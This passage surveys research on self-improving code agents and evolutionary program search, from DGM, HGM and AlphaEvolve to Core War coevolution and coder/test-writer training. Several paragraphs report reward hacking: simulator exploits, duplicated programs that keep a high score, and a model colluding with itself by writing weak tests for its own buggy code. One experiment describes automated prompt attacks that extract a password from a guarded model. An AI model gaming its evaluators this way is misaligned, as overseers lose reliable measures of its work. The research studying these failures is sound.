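Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants pass 12 of 40, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 28 of 40. A's own score is higher, at 60% against 40%, but HGM is more likely to choose B as the next parent because B and its descendants together pass 60% of their tasks, compared with 40% for A's family. HGM chooses partly at random, and the randomness has more effect on agents with few results, which gives little-tested families a chance.

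HGM also separates the creation of agents from their evaluation. DGM gives every working agent at least 60 tasks, even if it fails from the start. HGM assigns one task at a time and can give the next one to a more promising agent. It creates a new agent only when the number of evaluations so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of existing agents. After 800 evaluations, this rule allows about 55 agents, averaging about 15 tasks each.

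Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested whether family scores predict future progress by comparing each agent's rating with the best score among its descendants, leaving out the most directly overlapping results. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for HGM's rating and 0.29 for DGM's when agents with more evaluations were given more weight. When all agents were weighted equally, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.41. On Polyglot, HGM's rating had a much stronger correlation than DGM's under both weightings.

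All the searches on these 60 tasks started from the same agent, which scored 40%. HGM reached 56.7% and DGM 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The difference in computing time is more convincing, since HGM used 517 processor-hours and DGM used 1,231. On Polyglot, HGM reached 30.5% in 347 processor-hours and DGM reached 27.1% in 2,385. HGM used less computing time partly because it runs evaluations in parallel more efficiently, so family scores don't account for the whole difference.

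A longer HGM search used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On SWE-bench Lite tasks that were not in the search, the same agent's score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. The gain on unseen tasks shows that the agent did improve, but it was 5.3 points instead of 8.2, so some of the original gain may have been specific to the benchmark. HGM allocates evaluations more carefully than DGM, but both rely on whether agents pass or fail a fixed list of tasks.

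### AlphaEvolve and measured scores

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better programs and can score them by measures other than passing tests. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator scores the results. The model can then alter the high-scoring programs in the next round.

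The evaluator usually applies a pass-or-fail check to a program's output and then measures how good the output is, so correct programs can still be ranked against each other. In one test problem, the program must place 26 circles of any size inside a square with sides of length 1. The evaluator rejects overlapping circles and otherwise returns the sum of the radii. When the goal is speed, it checks the output and then measures the running time.

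In one of its best-known results, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or tables, of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that 2×2 matrices need only 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4 matrices. Applied repeatedly to large N×N matrices, the 48-multiplication method reduces the growth in the number of operations from about N^2.807 to N^2.792.

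AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for multiplication methods. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the evaluator ran each program several times from different random starting points, then returned the smallest number of multiplications found and how often the program reached it. The frequency is useful because the number of multiplications can only change in whole steps. A program that finds a 49-multiplication method more often can earn a better score before any program has found one with 48.

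With running time as the score, AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models. It found a way of dividing up the work that made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google has continued to use AlphaEvolve in its own infrastructure, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system reduced unnecessary writing to storage in the Spanner database by 20%.

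### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve leaves its language models unchanged, so everything it learns about a problem is in the stored programs. Two later systems also update the model's weights during the search.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) combines an AlphaEvolve-style archive with GRPO, which updates the model's weights. At each step, the model makes 16 attempts to improve each of 32 stored programs, and the evaluator's score serves as the reward. The researchers also ran the same search without weight updates, which provides a clean test of what the updates contribute.

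Training greatly improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on the circle problem. Its average was 2.350 after 200 steps with training, compared with 2.099 after 600 steps without. An 8-billion-parameter model came close to the best known answer either way, averaging 2.635984 with training and 2.635954 without. The model trained on circles also did better than the original on other mathematical problems, so it had learned something about improving programs in general.

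The archive was still essential. Training that always began from the initial program produced worse results than an untrained model with an archive. A model is very unlikely to write a record-breaking program in one attempt, but it can often improve a good one slightly.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, went further by training a model for one problem at a time. Their method, TTT-Discover, needs only one excellent answer, so it concentrates training on the best attempts rather than trying to raise the average reward. It weights an attempt with reward R in proportion to e^(βR) and adjusts β as the search proceeds. A run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

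One test of TTT-Discover was a competition to write a fast routine for graphics processors. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds on an Nvidia H100, and TTT-Discover's took 1,161. On an older A100, the times were 4,531 and 2,198 microseconds respectively, although speed was measured only on the H100 during training. The best of 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model took 5,390 microseconds on the H100. That comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the independent attempts also could not build on earlier programs. In another competition, TTT-Discover did no better than the top human entry.

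### How each kind of score runs out

A benchmark pass rate cannot exceed 100%. DGM's selection rule excludes agents with perfect scores from becoming parents, since they would have no failures left to fix. The rule also barely distinguishes between agents whose scores are high but not perfect. If two agents without children score 90% and 95%, the better one is less than 1% more likely to be selected. Other settings could make the rule favor the better agent more strongly, but the ceiling would remain, and faulty tests put the real ceiling below 100%. Leading models already score well on SWE-bench Verified, so a search that starts from one of them has much less room to improve than DGM had.

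Yang and colleagues' complaint that unit tests saturate applies to DGM's benchmark but not to a score based on running time, because a routine that beats the record by 10% scores higher than one that equals it, even if nobody knew that speed was possible.

The room for improvement on a measured score also runs out, but gradually. On the circle problem, AlphaEvolve first reached 2.635862, and a later version reached 2.635983. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover then matched that score. It may be the best possible, in which case better search can't raise it. In a broader trial of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

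Even tiny improvements can matter in mathematics. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered the theoretical upper bound on the number of operations needed to multiply very large N × N matrices to N^2.371177. The bound was just below N^2.376 in 1990, so decades of work have reduced the exponent by less than 0.005. Larger gains will likely require new mathematical ideas, according to the paper.

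Small differences in score are a problem for training, however. Suppose four attempts at a problem score 0.940, 0.945, 0.950 and, for one that crashes, −0.2. GRPO gives the three working programs advantages of +0.57, +0.58 and +0.59, so the model learns to avoid crashing but learns almost nothing about which program is best. Wang, Su and colleagues therefore stretch the useful range of scores. If 0.90 becomes 0 and 0.96 becomes 3, the same programs get +0.34, +0.57 and +0.80. Someone has to choose that range, and settings that worked for the larger model worked less well for the smaller one.

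When the best program's score is near the record, most changes lower it, so the model can also score higher by returning that program unchanged. ThetaEvolve discourages this by giving a negative score to any program that duplicates one in the archive.

### Choosing what to measure

A precise score is useful only if it measures the right thing, which can be hard to ensure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. They often noticed a missing requirement only after the system had produced an answer that didn't meet it.

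Small errors in an evaluator matter more as a search gets better. Wang, Su and colleagues trained with a circle-packing evaluator that allowed overlaps of up to one millionth. This raised their best score to 2.6359857, above the 2.635983 that leading systems reach when no overlap is allowed. They adjusted their solution to remove any overlap before claiming a record. They also found several mistakes in the published evaluator for another AlphaEvolve problem, which made it define a different problem from the intended one.

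An evaluator can also be correct but too narrow. The 48-multiplication method scores better on the measure that guided the search, but computers must also add and move numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives an improved version that needs 204 other operations, and does not claim that it runs faster on real machines. Similarly, the organisers of the graphics-processor competition noted that TTT-Discover's routine saved time by storing numbers at lower precision. The rules allowed this, but it could cause errors in a full application.

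An agent with more control over its own development still needs a score to judge its changes. DGM's agents could not change how the system chose parents or maintained the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure for making modifications. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed external evaluator "bounded", and distinguish it from improvement in systems that also change the criteria for success.

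Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the benchmark tasks as the agent improves, so that the search no longer depends on a single fixed objective. Adding opponents achieves this only if the opponents also change. In some searches for programs that fight in the game Core War, the opponents never change, so the win rate against them is another fixed score with a maximum of 100%.

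## From sorting networks to Core War: evolving programs against evolving opponents

The idea of evolving opponents is much older than language models that write code. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, programs whose quality is easy to measure exactly. Some runs used random tests, and others used tests that evolved to expose faults in the current networks.

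### Sorting networks with random tests

A sorting network sorts a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of steps. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Five steps are enough to sort any four numbers. They compare positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. If the list is 3, 1, 4, 2, the first two steps turn it into 1, 3, 2, 4. The next two change nothing, and the last swaps the 3 and the 2.

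Designers of sorting networks want the fewest comparisons that still sort every list. For 16 numbers, the best known design went from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 63 in 1964, then to 62 and 60 in 1969. Many people had thought 63 was the minimum. Checking a design is fairly easy, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list. A 16-number design can be checked with 2^16 = 65,536 lists.

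Hillis's search kept a population of 65,536 networks on a grid. In each generation, it ran every network on a random sample of lists and scored it by the share it sorted correctly. The better half produced the next generation by combining parts of neighbouring networks, with occasional random changes. All the networks began with the 32 comparisons that open most of the shortest known designs, which gave the search a head start. The encoding did not allow fewer than 60 comparisons, so the search could not beat the record.

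With random tests, the best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the design from 1962. The population tended to settle on a reasonable network that no small change would improve. Most tests also became too easy after the first few generations. Almost all the viable networks sorted most of the sampled lists, so their scores barely differed.

A small random test rarely exposes the fault in a nearly correct network. Suppose a network fails on 66 of the 65,536 lists of zeros and ones, or about 0.1%. It will pass a random sample of 20 lists about 98% of the time, and will then get the same result as a perfect network. A test set that contains any of those 66 lists will expose the fault every time.

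### Tests that evolve

Hillis then added a second population, the parasites, to find such lists. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists and shared a place on the grid with one network. The network's score depended on how many of those lists it sorted, and the parasite's score was the number the network got wrong. Parasites reproduced as networks did, so test lists spread when they exposed common faults.

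The best network found this way had 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Searches with parasites were also faster, because a few well-aimed tests per generation were enough. Populations with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, whereas those with parasites showed no sign of getting stuck after tens of thousands. Whenever a flawed network became common, the lists that defeated it became common too, which gave rarer designs an advantage.

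Hillis reports the best network from each method, not an average over a set number of runs, so the difference between 65 and 61 is only a rough measure of the benefit of parasites. Some of the difference may have come from running the parasite version for longer, although running the version without parasites for longer would probably have helped little, because it stalled early.

Sorting suits this kind of contest unusually well because any list is a valid test, its correct answer is obvious, and a good enough network can sort it. A parasite therefore cannot win by setting an impossible task, as a model that plants bugs in real software can.

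### Cycling

Later experiments showed that evolving opponents do not reliably produce progress. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) used simple number games to study one reason, which is that players can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such cycles can also occur among players that differ in overall ability.

Suppose each player has two skills, written as a pair of numbers, and a match depends only on the skill in which the players are closest. Let A be (2, 4), B be (4, 5) and C be (1, 6).

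- B beats A, because they are closest in the second skill, where B leads by 5 to 4.
- C beats B, because they are also closest in the second skill, where C leads by 6 to 5.
- A beats C, because they are closest in the first skill, where A leads by 2 to 1.

A population that always adopts the latest winner will go from A to B to C and back to A. Each champion beats the one before it, but the players' combined skill goes from 6 to 9 to 7 and back to 6.

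Simione and Nolfi (2019) describe cycling, in which populations abandon and later rediscover similar strategies, as the most common outcome of competitive coevolution experiments up to that point. They distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against past opponents) and global progress (against new opponents). Those experiments had not shown long-term global progress.

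### Disengagement

A contest can also become so one-sided that it gives no information. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, calls this disengagement. If none of the current networks can sort any of the parasites' lists, every network scores zero, and selection cannot favour a nearly correct network over a hopeless one.

Disengagement resembles a GRPO group in which every sample gets the same reward, but it can do more damage because an evolving population keeps reproducing and mutating even when all scores are equal. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, point out that a population close to the best solution is therefore likely to get worse.

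One remedy is to make the stronger side, here the parasites, less severe. Parasites no longer earn the highest reward by winning every time, so their opponents win sometimes and selection has differences between those opponents to act on. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) tested this on a simple model and then on sorting networks, and the results suggested that milder parasites could help in practical problems. The same reasoning applies to the proposer's reward when one language model sets tasks for another.

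### More effort without progress

Two sides can also keep improving one skill without getting better at anything else. In Cartlidge's example of two evolving populations of tennis players, one population starts hitting the ball harder because the other reacts slowly. The players keep gaining power but neglect accuracy, agility and stamina, until they can no longer cope with a good all-round opponent.

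The scores may not show any of this. If two populations both improve, or both get worse, at the same rate, each can keep winning half its matches. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a way to look for progress. They had each generation's champion play the champions of all earlier generations and plotted the results as a grid. Cartlidge explains that steady progress appears as a smooth change in shade, while cycling appears as diagonal bands. But the grid can be ambiguous, and it measures only what Simione and Nolfi call historical progress, so the tennis players could beat all their ancestors and still lose to an unfamiliar opponent.

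A measure from outside the contest is better where one exists. Hillis could test the best network of each generation on every possible list, which few other problems allow. Researchers who evolved backgammon players used an existing expert program as a fixed opponent. Scores against such an opponent eventually saturate too, but researchers can replace it without changing how the programs evolve, as long as it plays no part in selection.

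Some games also suit self-play better than others. Self-play produced one of the world's best backgammon players in the early 1990s, but Cartlidge notes that results in other games were less impressive. Backgammon's dice are a likely reason, since they lead even two fixed strategies into a wide range of positions.

### Keeping old opponents

One defence against cycling is to make each new player face old opponents as well as the latest one. The mathematician George Brown proposed an early version in 1951, called fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play.

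Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between facing only the latest predecessor and facing all of them. Suppose a single line of players starts with rock, and each new player has to do well against its predecessors. If only the latest one counts, the sequence repeats rock, paper, scissors forever. If all of them count, the second player is still paper, but the third has to face both rock and paper. Scissors would win once and lose once, while paper would win once and draw once, so paper is the better choice.

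Later players eventually switch to scissors and then to rock. They stay with each choice for longer and longer, and the overall mix approaches one third of each. No player in rock-paper-scissors is unbeatable, so a long history cannot produce one. A long history is more promising in games where one program can combine several strategies.

Keeping old opponents does not solve disengagement, because a new player can still lose to all of them or beat all of them. Even mixed results can mislead if the old opponents share a blind spot. Keeping them preserves the strategies they have already discovered but does not produce new ones.

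### The rules of Core War

These problems arise between actual programs in Core War, a programming game from 1984 that people still play competitively. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the game to study how a language model can evolve programs against a growing set of opponents. Core War is also one of the arenas in CodeClash.

Players write short programs, called warriors, in the assembly language Redcode. The game loads them into the same circular memory, which has 8,000 cells in this version. Each cell holds one instruction. A warrior begins with one process, meaning one place in the memory where it is executing instructions. The machine runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A process dies if it reaches a DAT instruction, and a warrior loses when all its processes are dead.

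Code and data share the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent or itself. Bombers scatter DAT instructions around memory so that an opponent might run one. Replicators copy themselves to new places, and scanners look for the opponent before attacking. A warrior can also start more processes, up to 8,000 in these experiments, which makes it harder to kill.

A small edit can turn a winning warrior into a losing one, and random edits to Redcode usually produce programs that don't work. Earlier researchers had evolved warriors by random mutation and recombination, but most of their methods worked well only with much smaller memories.

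### How Digital Red Queen works

Digital Red Queen (DRQ) starts with one warrior and adds a new champion in each round. The first champion evolves against the starting warrior, the second against the starting warrior and the first champion, and so on. Written as a formula, the aim in round t is

new champion = the warrior w with the highest expected fitness(w; w₀, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where w₀ is the starting warrior and the others are the champions of earlier rounds. The old champions stay unchanged. They all fight in the memory at once, unlike in fictitious play, where the new player faces an average of past strategies. This means that a warrior can gain when its opponents kill one another, so success in these crowded battles is not quite the same as being able to beat each opponent alone.

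Fitness depends on how long a warrior survives and how many others survive with it. With N warriors and a battle of T steps, each step is worth N/T points, which the surviving warriors divide equally:

fitness = sum, over every step the warrior survives, of (N / T) / (number of warriors still alive)

In an 80,000-step battle between two warriors, each gets 1 point if both survive to the end. If one dies after 20,000 steps, each has earned 0.25 by then, and the survivor collects the remaining 1.5 points, for a final score of 1.75 to 0.25. If the death comes after 60,000 steps instead, the score is 1.25 to 0.75.

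A warrior therefore scores higher the faster it wins or the slower it loses. Because the warriors start at random places in memory, Kumar and colleagues average the results of 20 battles.

Within each round, the search uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites to keep different kinds of warrior alive. It sorts warriors into a grid according to how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. Each cell of the grid holds only the fittest warrior of its kind. The search then repeats a short loop:

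1. It picks a warrior at random from the grid.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rewrites the warrior in a way that might improve it.
3. The new warrior fights the earlier champions, and the search records its fitness and behaviour.
4. If its cell is empty or holds a less fit warrior, the new warrior takes the place.

A new replicator with thousands of processes therefore cannot displace a mediocre scanner that has only one process, and the scanner may later lead to something better. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors in a single cell, so that only the fittest survived, the search did clearly worse, especially in later rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly needed its archive.

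The language model's role is deliberately simple. It gets a short Redcode manual and the program to change, but no report of how the program performed in battle. Battle results affect the search only through the choice of which warriors to keep. Larger models brought no significant improvement in preliminary trials, which suggests that the model's skill was not the main limit, at least when it worked without feedback.

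### Evolving against one fixed opponent

Kumar and colleagues first ran the search for a single round against one fixed, human-written warrior. They did this separately for each of 294 such warriors, making 1,000 attempts at a better program in each search.

| Programs tested against the 294 human warriors | Beat | Beat or tied |
|---|---|---|
| One program written directly by the model, on average | 1.7% | – |
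| Eight programs written directly by the model, taken together | 22.1% | – |
| All the evolved programs, taken together | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| One evolved program, on average | – | 27.9% |

The combined figures count a human warrior as beaten if any program in the set beats it. The 96.3% therefore shows that the search could nearly always find a program to counter a particular known opponent, which is impressive for a model that could hardly write a competent warrior unaided. But the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors, so its strengths were mostly specific to the warrior it trained against.

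Once a Core War program, called a warrior, reliably beats the fixed opponent it evolves against, it can improve its score only by winning sooner. The quickest way to do that may be a trick that exploits that one opponent's layout.

### Evolving against earlier champions

The main experiment ran the search separately from each of 96 starting warriors, with many rounds per run. Kumar and colleagues measured every champion's generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied in one-on-one battles. These battles did not affect which warriors survived the search, so they serve as a held-out benchmark. Any improvement on it must come from evolving warriors against one another.

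Average generality rose over the rounds. One evolved warrior, which Kumar and colleagues chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and beat or tied 84.5%. That is about three times the average for programs evolved against one opponent, though comparing averages with averages would be fairer.

They also varied how many earlier champions each new warrior had to face. When it faced only the latest champion, the runs produced many cycles of three warriors in which each beat the next. With a history of ten champions, which they treat as the full method, the total number of cycles fell by 77%. With the longer history, selection also penalises a new warrior for losing to champions older than its immediate predecessor.

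Generality rose at every history length, including the shortest, so the warriors were improving against outside opponents even in runs where champions often beat one another in circles. Counting cycles is therefore a poor substitute for testing on a held-out benchmark. A system can cycle often and still make progress, or have no cycles because it has stopped changing.

It is less certain that the changing opponents caused all of the improvement. A champion from a late round comes from much more search than a program from a single round of 1,000 attempts, and each round began with all the earlier champions in the grid. The experiment did not include an equally long search against one fixed opponent. Such a search might well have overfitted even more, but without that control it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the opponents and how much from the additional attempts.

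### What the warriors had in common

Over time, the warriors from the 96 runs became more alike in behaviour but not in source code. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior by its scores against all the human-written warriors, and found that these scores varied less between runs in later rounds.

The most successful warriors tended to start many processes while using little memory. One evolved warrior combined copying itself with bombing. Because a single program can contain two strategies, an evolutionary search can find a generalist, which may prevent rock-paper-scissors cycles in Core War.

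However, the convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run, and became visible only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. According to their fitted curve, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The results show a statistical tendency toward general-purpose behaviour, but no evidence that the search was about to find a best possible warrior.

### Where the signal weakens

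Keeping the full history of opponents protects against cycling but makes the contest more static. The newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round and one of ten by the tenth. Each new champion therefore changes the objective less than the one before, and the search gradually becomes more like a search against fixed tests. Keeping every opponent causes part of the slowdown in the warriors' behavioural change.

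Giving recent opponents more weight would keep the objective changing, but would also make programs more likely to lose the ability to beat old ones. Probably no single setting suits every game. The latest champion's weight should depend on whether it reveals a weakness that the older ones did not, which a rule based only on age doesn't measure.

Some programs written by the language model exploited gaps in the simulator that evaluated them, for example by making numbers grow extremely large, and Kumar and colleagues had to add code to handle these cases.

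Running the contests also takes time, because measuring one warrior's generality requires battles against 317 opponents. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried to predict generality from the source code alone, and a simple statistical model explained about 46% of the variation between warriors. They suggest that a predictor could one day filter out weak programs before the battles. Using it for the final score, however, would encourage reward hacking.

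As with AlphaEvolve, the weights of the model, here GPT-4.1 mini, stayed fixed, and all the improvement is in the stored programs. Experiments that train the weights are needed to test whether a model can learn from such contests in a way that helps it repair ordinary software.

### Foundation Model Self-Play

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) had earlier used language models to write programs for both sides of a contest. Its main game is Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle chases a slower but more agile evader. GPT-4o wrote 250 programs for each side. In the simplest version, each side keeps only its latest program, which the model rewrites using its score against the current opponent. A second version searches only for novelty. A third, Quality-Diversity Self-Play, keeps a collection of different strategies and replaces an old program when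 a similar one does better. It resembles MAP-Elites, except that the language model judges whether a strategy is new, whereas Kumar and colleagues distinguished programs by two features chosen in advance.

Another version tested how much the feedback mattered by giving the model the previous program and a request for a new one, but no scores. In a tournament between the best programs, this version's pursuer was also strong, and rated above two of the human designs. Quality-Diversity Self-Play was the only method with strong programs on both sides, but the differences could have been due to chance. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the model already knew good pursuit strategies from textbooks and public code. If so, Car Tag could not show much about the value of opponents, whatever the final ratings.

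The result is clearer in their second game, Gandalf, where an attacking program tries to extract a password from a language model protected by increasingly strict defences. Without scores, the attackers never got past levels 5 and 6. With scores, the three methods had median win rates of 60% to 100% on those levels, although none passed level 7. This is good evidence that feedback helps a search learn from a graded series of opponents, but the defences were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what a search gains when its opponents evolve.

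Dharna and colleagues then reversed the roles and had the model write new defences against 18 of the successful attackers. A defence also had to answer harmless questions, since otherwise it could have won by refusing everything. Within ten attempts, every method, including the one without scores, produced defences that none of the 18 attackers could break. These attackers were therefore no longer useful for comparing good defences, and further improvement would have required new ones.

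## A coder and a test writer trained against each other

Hillis's parasites were lists of numbers, whose correct sorted order is easy to work out. Tests for ordinary programs are harder to evolve because each needs an input and its correct output, and a language model can get that output wrong. Several research groups have nevertheless trained a model to write tests alongside the model that writes the programs, hoping that the tests will become harder as the programs improve.

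### What makes a generated test useful

A test is useful only if correct programs pass it and at least some faulty ones fail. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) calls these properties soundness and discriminativeness. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A model rewarded only for soundness can copy the example from the problem statement, while one rewarded only for tests that programs fail can give a wrong expected output or an input that breaks the problem's rules.

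Wrong tests are common even when nothing rewards them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that, before training, only 26.7% of the tests a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for CodeContests problems were correct. Wrong tests do the most harm when a program contains the same mistake. *CoSPlay* (2026) gives an example of a test whose input was valid but whose expected output was wrong, so a faulty program passed and a correct one failed.

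The simplest safeguard is to take each test's expected output from a program known to be correct. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) does this during training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), the model writes only code that generates inputs, and trusted human-written programs supply the outputs. Both methods need a correct program for every problem.

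### CURE: a matrix of programs and tests

CURE, built by Wang, Yang and colleagues, trains a single model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. CURE runs every program on every test and records the results in a matrix with a row for each program and a column for each test. The training data also include fixed tests, and CURE labels a program correct if it passes all of them and incorrect otherwise.

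The reward for a generated test then follows two rules:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass it.

Suppose the problem is to return the largest number in a list. Program A is correct. Program B keeps a running maximum that starts at 0, so it wrongly returns 0 when every number is negative. Program C returns the last number. Two candidate tests both use the list −5, −2, −7 but expect different outputs.

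| Program | Output | Test 1 expects −2 | Test 2 expects 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | −2 | pass | fail |
| B (incorrect) | 0 | fail | pass |
| C (incorrect) | −7 | fail | fail |
| Reward for the test | | +2 | −1 |

A trivial test, such as the list 1, 2, 3 with an expected output of 3, gets a reward of 0 because all three programs pass. A simpler scheme that gives 1 whenever every correct program passes would give this test the same reward as Test 1. When Wang, Yang and colleagues tried the simpler scheme on a 14-billion-parameter model, incorrect programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward.

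These rates matter because CURE also uses its tests to choose between programs, keeping the one that passes the most. Let q be the share of tests that are correct, a the chance that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong one. On average, each test favours a correct program over an incorrect one by

margin = q(1 − a) − (1 − q)b

If the margin is positive, adding more tests makes the choice of program more reliable. With CURE's rates, the margin is positive whenever more than about 13% of the tests are correct. A set of mostly wrong tests can therefore still identify the right program, as long as the tests don't share the same mistakes.

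The test writer's reward is only as accurate as the fixed tests used to label the programs. If those tests never include an all-negative list, program B is labeled correct. Test 1 then earns 0 because program B fails it. A test with the list 3, 1 and an expected output of 3 catches only program C and earns +1. CURE therefore does not reward its test writer for finding bugs that the fixed tests miss.

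The coder's reward is the number of fixed tests its code passes, and the generated tests don't count toward it. This reward can saturate, as it can with any fixed set of tests. Practice at writing tests may still help the coder, because both roles share the same weights.

After 350 training steps on 4,500 problems, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored an average of 5.3 percentage points higher on five benchmarks when they wrote one program per problem. The accuracy of their tests rose by 37.8 points. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained for only 50 steps, improved its program-writing score by about 1.5 points.

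In a separate experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues used tests from the trained 4-billion-parameter model as the reward for a new 14-billion-parameter coder. Over 150 steps, the coder improved about as much as with the fixed tests. Generated tests can therefore replace existing ones for training a new coder, but this test writer had learned from fixed tests and did not change while the new coder trained.

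### UTRL: taking turns

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, which trains the coder and the test writer in turns, as separate models. UTRL needs a correct reference solution for each problem but no existing tests. It discards any generated test that the reference solution fails, and the coder's reward is the share of the remaining tests its program passes.

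The test writer's reward has two parts:

reward = 0.85 × share of programs caught + 0.15 × valid tests / max(number of tests, 12)

A program is caught if it fails at least one valid test. If the test writer produces 12 tests, 9 of them valid, and they catch 4 of the coder's 8 programs, its reward is 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.75, or about 0.54.

The formula discourages both invalid tests and overly basic ones. When Lee and colleagues removed the second part, more than half of the tests were invalid. When they kept it but removed the minimum of 12, the model wrote only two or three basic tests copied from the problem statement, which kept the share of valid tests high.

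In the main comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 32 programs for each of 945 competition problems, and different sets of tests were used to pick one program per problem. With tests from a 4-billion-parameter model before UTRL training, the chosen program was correct for 9.8% of the problems. Training raised this to 14.9%, compared with 13.3% for tests from GPT-4.1 and 10.9% for tests from GPT-4o. The benchmark's own tests reached 20.3%, so training closed about half the gap between the untrained model's tests and the benchmark's.

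The coder's results are less favourable to evolving tests. It solved 15.3% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 15.9% for a coder trained on the dataset's own tests and under 12% for one trained on GPT-4o's tests. UTRL is therefore a good substitute when a dataset has solutions but no tests.

The two models also took only a few turns training. Against the original coder, the test writer levelled off after about 50 steps, at 63% of programs caught. The coder then trained for 330 steps, and the share caught fell to 37.5%. With further training, the test writer raised it to 44.7%. The stronger coder had given the test writer something new to learn, which fits the case for coevolution.

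A third round brought no notable improvement. About 85% of the coder's programs still failed the benchmark's own tests, so there were bugs left to find, but the test writer was probably not good enough to find them. Lee and colleagues expect a larger test writer to keep improving for longer, but they did not test this over more rounds.

### Collusion between coder and test writer

The test writers in CURE and UTRL see only the problem description. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bug they can miss. The problem is to find how far each lantern must shine to light a whole street. One faulty program checks the gaps between lanterns and the far end of the street, but not the near end. If the street is 10 units long and the lanterns stand at 8 and 9, the answer is 8, but the program returns 1. A test writer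 that could read the program would see which case is missing instead of having to guess from the problem description.

Letting the test writer read the program creates a new risk if one model plays both roles. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue in Code-A1 that such a model can collude with itself. It might write the faulty lantern program and then test it only on streets with a lantern at the near end. The program would pass, and the reward for passing can outweigh the penalty for weak tests. The model doesn't have to plan this, because training reinforces whatever combination of habits earns the most reward overall.

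Code-A1 therefore uses two models with opposed rewards. The coder's reward rises when its programs pass the tests, and the test writer's rises when they fail. This gives the test writer no incentive to write easy tests, even though it can read the coder's program.

The argument is plausible, but Wang, Yan and colleagues did not measure collusion. The single model in their comparison wrote its tests without access to the programs. Whether collusion increases a model's reward also depends on how training assigns rewards. If each test is rewarded only for the faults it exposes, an easy test gets no reward even when the same model wrote the program.

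Tang and colleagues use one model for both roles and let it read the program it is testing. A test earns a reward only if the reference solution confirms the expected output and a faulty program fails. They train the two roles in separate stages. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of problems across four benchmarks, a relative improvement of at least 40% over other methods built on the same model. Much of that gain may come from a further step in which the model repairs its programs, but the result suggests that training can prevent collusion even when one model fills both roles.

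### Code-A1's reference solutions and store of failures

Opposed rewards remove the incentive to write easy tests but create one to write wrong or impossible tests. Code-A1 therefore runs every test input on a reference solution, discards inputs that cause an error, and corrects wrong expected outputs. Wrong expected outputs still lower the test writer's reward, because half of that reward is the share of its tests that were valid as written. Tests became trivial when the whole reward depended on validity, and training became unstable when none of it did.

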